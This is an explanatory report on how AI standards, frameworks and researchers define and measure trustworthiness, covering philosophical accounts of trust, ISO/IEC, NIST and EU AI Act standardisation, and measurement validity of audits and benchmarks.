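# Defining and Measuring Trustworthiness in AI Standards and Frameworks

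## What do trust, trustworthiness and standards mean here?

Governments, standards bodies and many companies use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for the kind of artificial intelligence they want people to build and use. They usually define it as a list of properties, such as accuracy, robustness, transparency and fairness. They also publish standards and guidance on how developers should achieve those properties and how auditors should check for them.

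The phrase "trustworthy AI" entered European policy through an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 then set two aims for European policy, to promote the uptake of AI and to deal with the risks of some of its uses. The Commission reasoned that a lack of trust was holding uptake back. In 2021 it proposed the AI Act, now the EU's general law on AI. According to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), the 2019 guidelines inspired that proposal. The Commission still links trust to uptake, and its page about standards for the AI Act says it expects them to "foster trust and market acceptance".

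A policy of this kind aims both to make people willing to use AI and to make AI deserve that willingness, but it can achieve either aim without the other.

### An attitude and a property

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on something or someone despite uncertainty and the risk of harm. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, or of the people behind it, that justify trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property.

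*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes a case of misplaced trust in which a user believes a program's predictions because its interface looks polished. The belief may be true, since a well-funded project can afford both a good interface and a good model. But the user would still believe the predictions if someone ruined the model and left the interface unchanged. The paper cites a real example from medicine, a 2018 study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

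A loan officer's distrust would be misplaced if she overrode a credit-scoring program because its screens looked twenty years old, even though it had an excellent record on the kind of applicants she sees. She would then turn away people who would have repaid. Her distrust, like the first user's trust, has nothing to do with how well the program works. Following earlier research on automation, Jacovi and colleagues link too much trust to misuse of a technology and too little trust to disuse.

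They call trust "warranted" only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher would measure how much people trust a system, change how good the system really is, and then measure their trust again. The researcher could handicap the system or secretly replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. They concede that researchers have done little work of this kind.

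Philosophers use the word differently, which matters to anyone who relies on a certificate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone or something that really is trustworthy. A person can have good evidence for trusting something that turns out to be untrustworthy.

### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

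Much of this argument goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there. They may rely on security guards to frighten off the poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. For Baier, the difference shows in how people may react to failure, because someone who trusts can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

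On this view, an AI system is like Kant's habits, which people could rely on but not trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares AI systems against the conditions for trust between people. When one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes him competent and is vulnerable if he fails. She may also feel betrayed if he fails, and she believes he acts from good will towards her or from a commitment to what he ought to do. Ryan grants that an AI system can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but argues that it cannot meet the others because it feels nothing about the people who depend on it and nobody can hold it morally responsible.

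Some theorists drop betrayal and motive from the definition and treat trust as a rational prediction of performance. Ryan replies that this is reliance, not trust. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his conduct without trusting him.

Ryan also has a practical worry that calling a product trustworthy draws responsibility away from the firms that make and deploy it. He does not object to trusting those firms or the people in them. He argues that users of the auction site eBay rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company.

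The objection is that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI, much as colour words do not apply to numbers, though it is easily mistaken for the claim that AI is untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues, who explain this distinction, quote Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's own expert group and called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

The argument depends on the premise that trust involves motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with Baier's version of this premise, which bases trust on good will. People seem to trust strangers without presuming good will from them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Ryan is less vulnerable to these objections than Baier because he also accepts accounts that base trust on responsibility rather than good will.

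Another objection appeals to ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, and *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics, argues that it counts against a theory of trust if the theory implies that all these people are mistaken. This objection seems fairly weak, because Zanotti and colleagues observe that people use "trust" and "reliance" almost interchangeably in everyday language, so their choice of word can hardly show which one they mean.

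A more constructive response is to find something in a machine that could serve as an obligation. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. According to *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), they hold that an artefact's obligations come from its functions, both those its designer intended and those it has acquired through a history of performing well. On this account, good will can add to trustworthiness but is not required for it.

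Jacovi and colleagues offer what amounts to a reply to Ryan, though they were not writing in response. They agree that AI has no real intentions, but they keep the word "trust" because people treat AI systems, unlike stools, as if they had intentions. They define all trust in AI relative to a "contract", a stated or implied commitment about how the system will behave. A model is trustworthy *to a contract* if it is capable of meeting that commitment. The same system can therefore be trustworthy in one respect and not in another, like a word processor that its owner expects to handle short documents but crash on long ones. Trustworthiness also depends on context. A medical classifier may do well on samples resembling its training data and badly on unusual ones, even though its stated task is the same. They suggest the requirements in the 2019 guidelines as a source of useful contracts, and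 they insist that developers should make the contract explicit.

This leaves out the developer. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in the people behind a system as ordinary trust between persons, and leave it for future work. Ryan would say that this is the only real trust involved. Someone may also be wrong to trust a system to keep a contract because, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, her belief may bear no relation to what the system can do.

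Still, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Neither thinks that present systems have good will, and what Ryan calls being reliable at a task is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call being trustworthy to a contract. On either view, the label "trustworthy" is incomplete, because a buyer also needs to know what the system can be relied on to do and who will answer for it if it fails. Standards are one way to record this information.

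### The kinds of document

A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out terms, requirements, test methods or guidance. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes international standards on AI. It is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, formed in 2018. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 in June 2021 to write European AI standards, including those meant to support the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework.

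The documents these bodies produce do very different jobs, and a company that "follows an AI standard" may be doing any of several things.

| Kind of document | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology standard | Definitions for other documents to reuse | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), on AI concepts and terminology |
| Technical report | Survey and explanation, with no requirements to meet | ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), an overview of trustworthiness in AI |
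| Management-system standard | Requirements for how an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI |
| Test method | Procedures and measures for assessing a property | ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), on the performance of systems that classify things |
| Voluntary framework | Guidance for organising practice, not itself a certifiable standard | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) |
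| Harmonised standard | European requirements written at the Commission's request to support a law, and cited in the EU's Official Journal | EN 18286 (2026), on quality management for AI providers |

Management-system standards are probably the easiest kind to misread. An organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor about its processes, such as who reviews risks and how it keeps records. The certificate does not show that any particular product is accurate. It also does not show compliance with European law. The European Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard instead.

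*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the convention that European drafters follow for wording standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can disregard a recommendation and still conform to the standard.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

EU legislators tend to write duties in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission starts the process by sending the European standards organisations a request listing the legal provisions that need support, the kind of document wanted and the target dates. It sent the request for AI in May 2023. The request concerned high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories such as recruitment or credit scoring that face the AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban. It now covers ten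 areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The ten also include conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that a system meets the requirements set for it.

CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations behind JTC 21, then accept the request, and the committee's working groups write a draft under national delegations. They can adopt an international standard whole where one fits the law. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft. The drafters also prepare an annex that matches the standard's requirements to specific provisions of the AI Act, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the matches. National standards bodies then gather comments on the draft through a public enquiry and hold a formal vote after revisions.

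A published standard gains special legal force only after the Commission has reviewed its substance against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

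Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider still has to comply with the law, and that the presumption changes the burden of evidence. Without a standard to cite, each provider would have to devise its own proof that its methods were adequate, and each assessor would have little to compare that proof against. The presumption also extends only as far as the annex, so a provider that follows a standard on quality management gains no presumption about the accuracy of its system.

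That limit currently has practical effects. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first citation came in October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October and identifies the standard as EN 18286, on quality management. The other requested standards were still in development that month. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It directs their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

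In 2026 the EU also amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk AI. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the delay in standards as one reason. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the categories that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

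## How do standards and frameworks define trustworthiness?

The ISO/IEC technical report *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". ISO and IEC used the same definition in TS 5723 (2022), a vocabulary that, according to AI Standards Hub's *Strategies and roadmaps*, covers systems and their associated services.

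TR 24028 adds, in notes to its definition of trustworthiness, that the characteristics that matter depend on the sector, product, data and technology, and that these characteristics need verification. It gives twelve examples, including reliability, privacy and safety. It also applies the term to data, services and whole organisations, so a company as well as its software can be called trustworthy.

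The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness requires proof, whereas in everyday speech a person can be trustworthy without anyone being able to prove it. Under this definition, a system that satisfied everybody but left no evidence of having done so would not count as trustworthy. This requirement suits documents that auditors have to use, but the definition leaves open whose expectations they should consider.

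### Whose expectations count?

ISO/IEC define a stakeholder as any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes it is affected. For software that screens job applicants, the definition covers the employer, the applicants, the recruiters whose work changes, the supplier, the regulator and probably a trade union, without ranking them.

The definition also provides no test of which expectations are legitimate. An applicant who pastes the job advertisement into his CV in invisible white text expects the hiring software to rank him near the top. He is a stakeholder, but nobody would call the software less trustworthy for disappointing him. Readers assume that the expectations must be legitimate, but they have to get their idea of legitimacy from elsewhere, such as the law or a moral argument.

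"Expect" is also ambiguous, since it can mean to predict or to demand. A woman whose last forty applications went unanswered may predict that the software will reject her too, and a rejection would then meet her expectation. ISO/IEC presumably mean demands, because if they meant predictions, a system could be made trustworthy just by lowering people's hopes for it.

Their definition of trust has a similar gap. TR 24028 defines trust as the degree of confidence that a user or other stakeholder has that a product or system "will behave as intended", and the intentions are usually those of the developer or the buyer. A job applicant can fear screening software precisely because they are confident it will behave as the employer intends.

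### What does verification check?

ISO/IEC define verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. Validation is confirmation, also through objective evidence, that the system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, and is meant to show that the developers built the right system. The intended use is normally the one described in the information supplied with the product.

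So neither procedure checks an expectation directly. Somebody first has to turn the expectation into a requirement that a system could pass or fail. Suppose applicants expect fair consideration. One developer might translate this as "the software does not read names", and another as "men and women reach the interview at similar rates". An auditor could gather objective evidence about either requirement, but the evidence would not show which translation was right. (Competing formulas for fairness raise problems of their own, which a later section takes up.)

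"Verifiable" is also a weaker word than "verified". A system can meet the definition's wording if somebody could check it, even though nobody has.

### A system that screens job applicants

A retailer that receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs might buy software that scores them and passes the top 200 to its recruiters.

The retailer expects a good shortlist at low cost and wants to keep the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot write their CVs to fit them. Applicants expect the software to read their CVs correctly and judge them on things relevant to the job. Those it rejects would like to know why, but an honest explanation would reveal part of the scoring rules. The regulator expects the retailer not to discriminate unlawfully and to keep records that would show whether it had. To check for discrimination, however, the retailer may need to know applicants' sex or ethnic origin,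 which many applicants expect to keep private.

Applicants also disagree with one another. A parent returning to work after five years at home wants the software to ignore the gap, while a competing applicant who worked through those years wants his experience to count.

Suppose the retailer requires that recruiters who have not seen the scores rate at least 160 of the 200 shortlisted people as suitable. They rate 170 as suitable, so the software passes, and the retailer has objective evidence that its expectation is met. But the applicants worry mainly about the other 1,800 people, some of whom were suitable and never heard back. The retailer could check this by having recruiters read a sample of the rejected applications, but that would take some of the time it bought the software to save. The applicants' expectation is therefore verifiable, but it may well stay unverified because only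 the retailer can check it and has little reason to.

Jacovi and colleagues would say that the software is trustworthy to the retailer's contract and perhaps not to the one the applicants had in mind. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't tie trustworthiness to a particular contract in this way. A supplier who repeats it without naming a stakeholder therefore seems to promise that the software meets everyone's expectations, which no software could do in this case.

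The law settles some of these conflicts, because the retailer has to obey the regulator even if it would prefer not to. But discrimination law may not specify how much a five-year gap should count, and where it doesn't, the employer has to decide.

The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness is about as good as a general vocabulary can offer. If it ranked stakeholders, it would have to rank them the same way for recruitment software and for pacemakers. ISO/IEC deliberately left that choice to context, as the notes show. This is reasonable in a dictionary, but anyone who uses the word in a contract or certificate still has to name the stakeholders, their expectations and the test.

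TR 24028 also excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. It defines trust as a matter of degree but offers no scale for trustworthiness, so a supplier cannot cite the report to show that its product is more trustworthy than a competitor's.

### Three lists of characteristics

Most people who work with these documents encounter trustworthiness as a list. The table groups similar entries from TR 24028, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) and the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group.

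| Topic | ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | EU expert group (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | Reliability, availability, quality, usability | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safety | Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Withstanding attack and failure | Security, resilience, integrity, authenticity | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
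| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Openness | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
| Answerability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | Not listed | Not listed | Human agency and oversight |
| Society and environment | Not listed | Not listed | Societal and environmental well-being |
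| **Is fairness listed?** | **No** | **Yes:** fair, with harmful biases managed | **Yes:** diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |

NIST and the EU expert group include fairness in their lists, but ISO/IEC do not. However, ISO/IEC introduce their twelve characteristics with "for instance", so a stakeholder who expects fairness can add it. Elsewhere, TR 24028 defines bias as favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others, and has a section on strategies for reducing it.

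The omission is probably related to where the vocabulary came from. ISO/IEC took their definitions of reliability and integrity from an information security standard, and those of security and trust from a software quality standard. Engineers in those fields mostly ask whether a system works and resists attack, and the question of whether it treats people justly is newer to them.

Only the European list includes human control and the effects on society and the environment. NIST discusses both subjects when it names human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as core concepts of responsible AI, but it does not list them as characteristics of a trustworthy system.

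Even lists that include the same term may define it differently. ISO/IEC define accountability as a property that allows an entity's actions to be traced uniquely to that entity. A good log file might meet that definition. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) gathers a much more demanding set of accountability measures from research on AI in public services, including rights to challenge an automated decision and obtain redress, and an independent tribunal or ombudsman.

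A list of characteristics also doesn't by itself show what to do when two of them conflict. For example, privacy and fairness conflict when a retailer needs data on ethnic origin to check for discrimination. For such conflicts, the EU expert group advised developers to look for an ethically acceptable trade-off and, if none exists, not to proceed with the system in that form.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

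ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable before a system can be called safe. Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission made a similar judgement about risk the test of trustworthiness as a whole.

Their evidence comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. One recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of a law) called for conformity assessments of high-risk systems before sale, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Under another, the requirements for these systems should keep them from posing unacceptable risks to important public interests. Article 9 required that any risk left after the provider's precautions be acceptable. The Commission also proposed to ban some practices because it considered them unacceptable.

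Laux and colleagues trace this language to the expert group's guidelines, since the Commission's 2020 White Paper did not use it. For example, the group asks developers in a checklist whether they can tell if their system makes an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions".

Laux and colleagues infer that the proposal equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, though none of these passages defines it that way. They reason that passing the assessment is supposed to ensure trustworthiness, and that a system passes if it meets requirements designed to make its risks acceptable. The inference seems fair for high-risk systems, but saying that the proposal "conflates" the two is strong wording.

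In the Act as adopted in 2024, a recital still links trustworthiness to conformity assessment before sale, and Article 9 still sets acceptability as the test for residual risk. The Act also still aims at AI that is "human-centred and trustworthy", a phrase quoted in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025). According to the European Parliament, it still regulates systems by the risks they pose. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft standard on risk management that includes methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk".

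Laux and colleagues also criticised the proposed Act for defining roles for providers, users and public authorities but none for the people about whom a system makes decisions. The adopted Act now gives those people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, so it would probably not apply to the retailer. ETUC mentions a guide to these assessments, from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a partner organisation, that recommends involving the people who may be affected.

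### Acceptable to whom?

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and under the proposal developers would mostly have made that judgement themselves. For many high-risk systems, they could choose between an internal check and an outside auditor. In the retailer's case, the software company would decide how many suitable applicants it is acceptable to lose. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic because it leaves the decision to experts, whose view of a risk may differ greatly from the public's.

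Laux and colleagues found some evidence that the two views diverge. In a Japanese study by Aoki, people trusted a government chatbot less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste, yet neither area would have counted as high-risk under the proposal. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin for a claim about Europe, since none of the empirical studies in their review had participants from the EU.

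The idea of acceptable risk is also harder to apply when harm is defined more broadly. TR 24028 defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, which would not cover a woman whom the software wrongly rejects. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a European standard still in preparation, includes interference with fundamental rights, which can be economic or psychological and can occur without the person's knowledge. This definition covers an applicant who loses a job to hidden discrimination. Engineers are used to setting an acceptable rate of mechanical failure, but an acceptable rate of discrimination is much stranger to write into a specification. The expert group held that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other goods.

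### Trustworthiness as a continuing process

Laux and colleagues propose treating trustworthiness as something that developers and the institutions using AI must maintain through repeated controls, communication and accountability. They think it is futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale.

The possibility of holding someone to account does not justify trust unless somebody uses it. The same objection applies to the word "verifiable" in the ISO/IEC definition, because somebody has to do the verifying. Most people cannot examine an AI system themselves, so they rely on intermediaries such as auditors, who must also be trustworthy. Laux and colleagues doubt that legal requirements of independence will be enough, because the proposal let developers choose and pay the outside bodies that assess them, and an assessor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be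 lenient.

Their other reason is that people may respond to the wrong signals. In another study by Aoki, people were more likely to trust a nursing-care plan made with AI if they were told that a human remained involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by adding a human overseer who has little effect on the outcome, which would increase trust without improving the system.

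The Act's approach still has much in its favour. According to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, the Act regulates AI through the EU's existing product safety system. That system has to produce a decision about whether a product may go on sale. No product is free of risk, so the decision needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which a process that never ends cannot supply. A threshold also makes the value judgement easier to find. If the software company has to record which risks it considers acceptable, a regulator can dispute that specific judgement.

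The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and a substantial modification can call for a new assessment. This makes the Act less of a one-off test than Laux and colleagues suggest when they describe it as drawing a bright line between trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. CEN's draft requires systems to record events automatically throughout their life, partly to support monitoring after sale.

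A threshold for entering the market and a duty of continuing scrutiny are compatible, and a regulator could reasonably want both. The argument of Laux and colleagues is strongest as a criticism of the label "trustworthy". Passing the threshold shows that a provider, and perhaps an assessor, judged the remaining risks acceptable at a certain time. The label suggests more than that, especially to job applicants who had no part in the judgement. Laux and colleagues write about public services, where people often cannot refuse to deal with the institution, but an applicant who needs a job may not have much more choice.

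### The European framework that split into five

JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, set out to write a general standard on trustworthiness. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the project as "trustworthiness characterisation". By spring 2024, the project was called the "AI trustworthiness framework". It later received the number prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

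DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's project record, describes the planned document as containing terminology, general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. The method might have provided a procedure for working out whose expectations matter in a given case, which is part of what the ISO/IEC definition lacks. The committee circulated a working draft to national experts in November 2024. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) presents it as an "entry point" to more detailed standards, such as those on data quality and cybersecurity.

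In 2025 the committee divided the framework in two. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. When the Part 2 project began in May 2025, DIN still included the adaptation method in its scope. By February 2026, ETUC's published descriptions of the two parts no longer included the method. The committee then divided the framework again, and each of the five subjects now has its own part.

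| Subject | Part in 2025 | Part now | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1 | 1 | CEN submitted the draft to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | DIN lists a German edition of the draft for January 2027, still under the old title |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October |
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 | Project began on 4 August 2026; DIN lists no draft |
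| Robustness | 2 | 5 | Project began on 4 August 2026; DIN lists no draft |

Because the parts are separate, the committee can finish the one on logging before it agrees on robustness. Fairness has no part of its own because the committee covers bias in a different standard, prEN 18283.

The loss of the adaptation method is more serious. *Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 paper on the robustness standards, argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate, so an assessor has to know all three. For the screening software, that might mean checking that an applicant's score stays the same when she saves her CV in a different file format. *Lost in Vagueness* notes that the Commission, in its request to the standards bodies, recognised the need for a range of technical options to suit a system's purpose,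 but finds that the planned standards do not yet offer that detail. The new part on robustness could still provide it, as work on that part has only just begun.

The general definition seems to have been dropped, as the method was. The May 2026 draft of Part 1 defines 26 terms, from "provider" to "hazardous situation", but not "trustworthiness", though the word is still in the title. The framework was meant to explain how the AI Act standards fit together. A separate technical report on their architecture now does this, but a technical report contains no requirements.

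The committee could still define the word in a later part, but national experts who ask for a definition during an enquiry may have to wait for it. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary shortcut that lets drafts of urgently needed AI standards skip the formal vote if they succeed at the enquiry. The committee then addresses the experts' comments in the next version.

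## Can trustworthiness be measured?

An auditor who wants objective evidence that a system is robust or fair has to measure these properties, but nobody can observe them directly. Social scientists have the same problem with intelligence and social class, and they have developed ways to check whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods to AI and other computer systems.

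### Constructs and the numbers that stand in for them

A construct is a property that people have to infer from things they can observe. Operationalising a construct means choosing what to observe and how to turn it into a result. For example, a researcher might operationalise social class through income, but this would place a wealthy artist who earns little in too low a class.

Measuring even simple quantities requires choices. A kitchen designer who measures a client's standing height will set the worktop at the wrong height if the client uses a wheelchair. More seriously, the British benefits system Universal Credit counted wages over one-month periods based on the date of a person's claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits they needed. Each payment was recorded correctly, but the rule for converting payments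 into monthly income was wrong.

Robustness is a construct too. A tester might operationalise the robustness of the retailer's screening software as the share of applicants whose scores stay the same when the file format changes. Anyone could repeat that test, but it covers only one of the many disturbances the software could encounter.

### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach call a measurement reliable if similar inputs give similar results. The main check is to repeat the measurement later, when the construct should not have changed. They give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. His school system scored him with a statistical model that infers a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test results. He received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring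 something else.

A reliable measurement can still be wrong every time. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds. The warning signs in the table are invented examples for software that scores job applicants on suitability.

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Experienced shop managers score below people who have never worked |
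| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The score counts years of experience but ignores skill with customers |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Scores barely match the ratings of a careful interview panel |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with things it should not? | Scores rise with the quality of the CV's layout |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to calculate it? | High scorers do no better after a year in the job |
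| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Training that is known to improve performance leaves scores unchanged |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Applicants copy phrases from the advertisement to raise their scores |

A health-care case shows why these checks matter. Some American health systems used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Its developers used future costs as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, in one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them for the same level of need.

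Jacobs and Wallach treat the first finding as a failure of discriminant validity and the second as a failure of predictive validity. An ordinary accuracy test could have missed both failures, because the software might have predicted costs very well.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people as reoffending.

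Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity.

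*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. This seems too strong. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, and a set of programming tasks at least shows whether a model can do those tasks. The problem arises when a developer presents the result as a measure of something broader, such as intelligence or trustworthiness.

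Combining many benchmarks helps to some extent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues for applying the formal models of measurement theory to benchmark results, since many separate measurements should give a better estimate than one. But combining measurements won't remove an error they all share, as the example of arrests shows.

### Verification, validation and validity

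Validity is a property of the measurements on which verification and validation depend. It is easy to confuse with these two checks, which ISO/IEC define. According to Bisconti and Galisai, verification concerns the product, and validation concerns how well the product fits its purpose.

The retailer's software could pass both checks and still measure suitability poorly. A laboratory might verify that it gives a CV the same score in two file formats. The retailer might then validate it in real hiring, using its recruiters' ratings of the shortlist. But those ratings are themselves a measurement of suitability. If recruiters prefer people who resemble existing staff, and the software does too, it will pass validation because it shares their preference.

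In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers at two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, approach trustworthiness. They found 241 articles from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness", excluded six extended abstracts, and screened the other 235. They then analysed the 43 that contributed to understanding a system's trustworthiness.

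Of those 43 articles, 34 reported no explicit verification or validation. The review's discussion section gives this share as "nearly half", but 34 of 43 is 79%. About a third of the 43 articles were normative and would not be expected to include a field test. Even if all of those are among the 34, about 20 empirical studies did not explicitly check their measurements.

Five of the other nine articles relied on surveys. A survey can show what people think of a system, so it is much better evidence of whether they trust the system than of whether the system is trustworthy.

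Mehrotra and colleagues found this confusion between trust and trustworthiness in other studies too. Some researchers gave people questionnaires or recorded how often they followed a system's advice, while others calculated technical measures such as precision, and both groups said they were measuring trustworthiness. The review does not count how many studies confused the two. The mistake matters because a developer could raise the questionnaire score without improving the system, as Jacovi and colleagues' example of the polished interface shows.

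The reviewers also had trouble agreeing with one another. Three of them independently classified a quarter of the articles, and their agreement was initially 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion. Since specialists needed that long to agree on what an article says about trustworthiness, a buyer can't assume that two suppliers mean the same thing by it.

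The review covers only two conferences, both devoted to ethics. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 articles, but robustness in only four and safety in three. Engineers who test robustness mostly publish elsewhere and may never use the word "trustworthiness", so the review probably understates how much testing researchers do.

In an earlier review with a wider search, *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) examined 392 papers and based their findings on 34. They concluded that evaluation of trustworthy AI depends mainly on self-assessment, and that evaluators used inconsistent criteria even in similar industries. Fairness had some of the most developed automated tests, but a person still had to decide what was fair for each use.

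### What laboratories can measure repeatably

Several components of trustworthiness are much easier to measure than the whole. Accuracy, in its simplest form, is the share of cases a system gets right. A laboratory can also measure robustness to changes the tester specifies in advance, and calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches its success rate.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give formulas for these and other properties of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as changing a customer's booking. (They use "reliability" for a group of properties of the agent. Jacobs and Wallach use it for a property of the measurement.)

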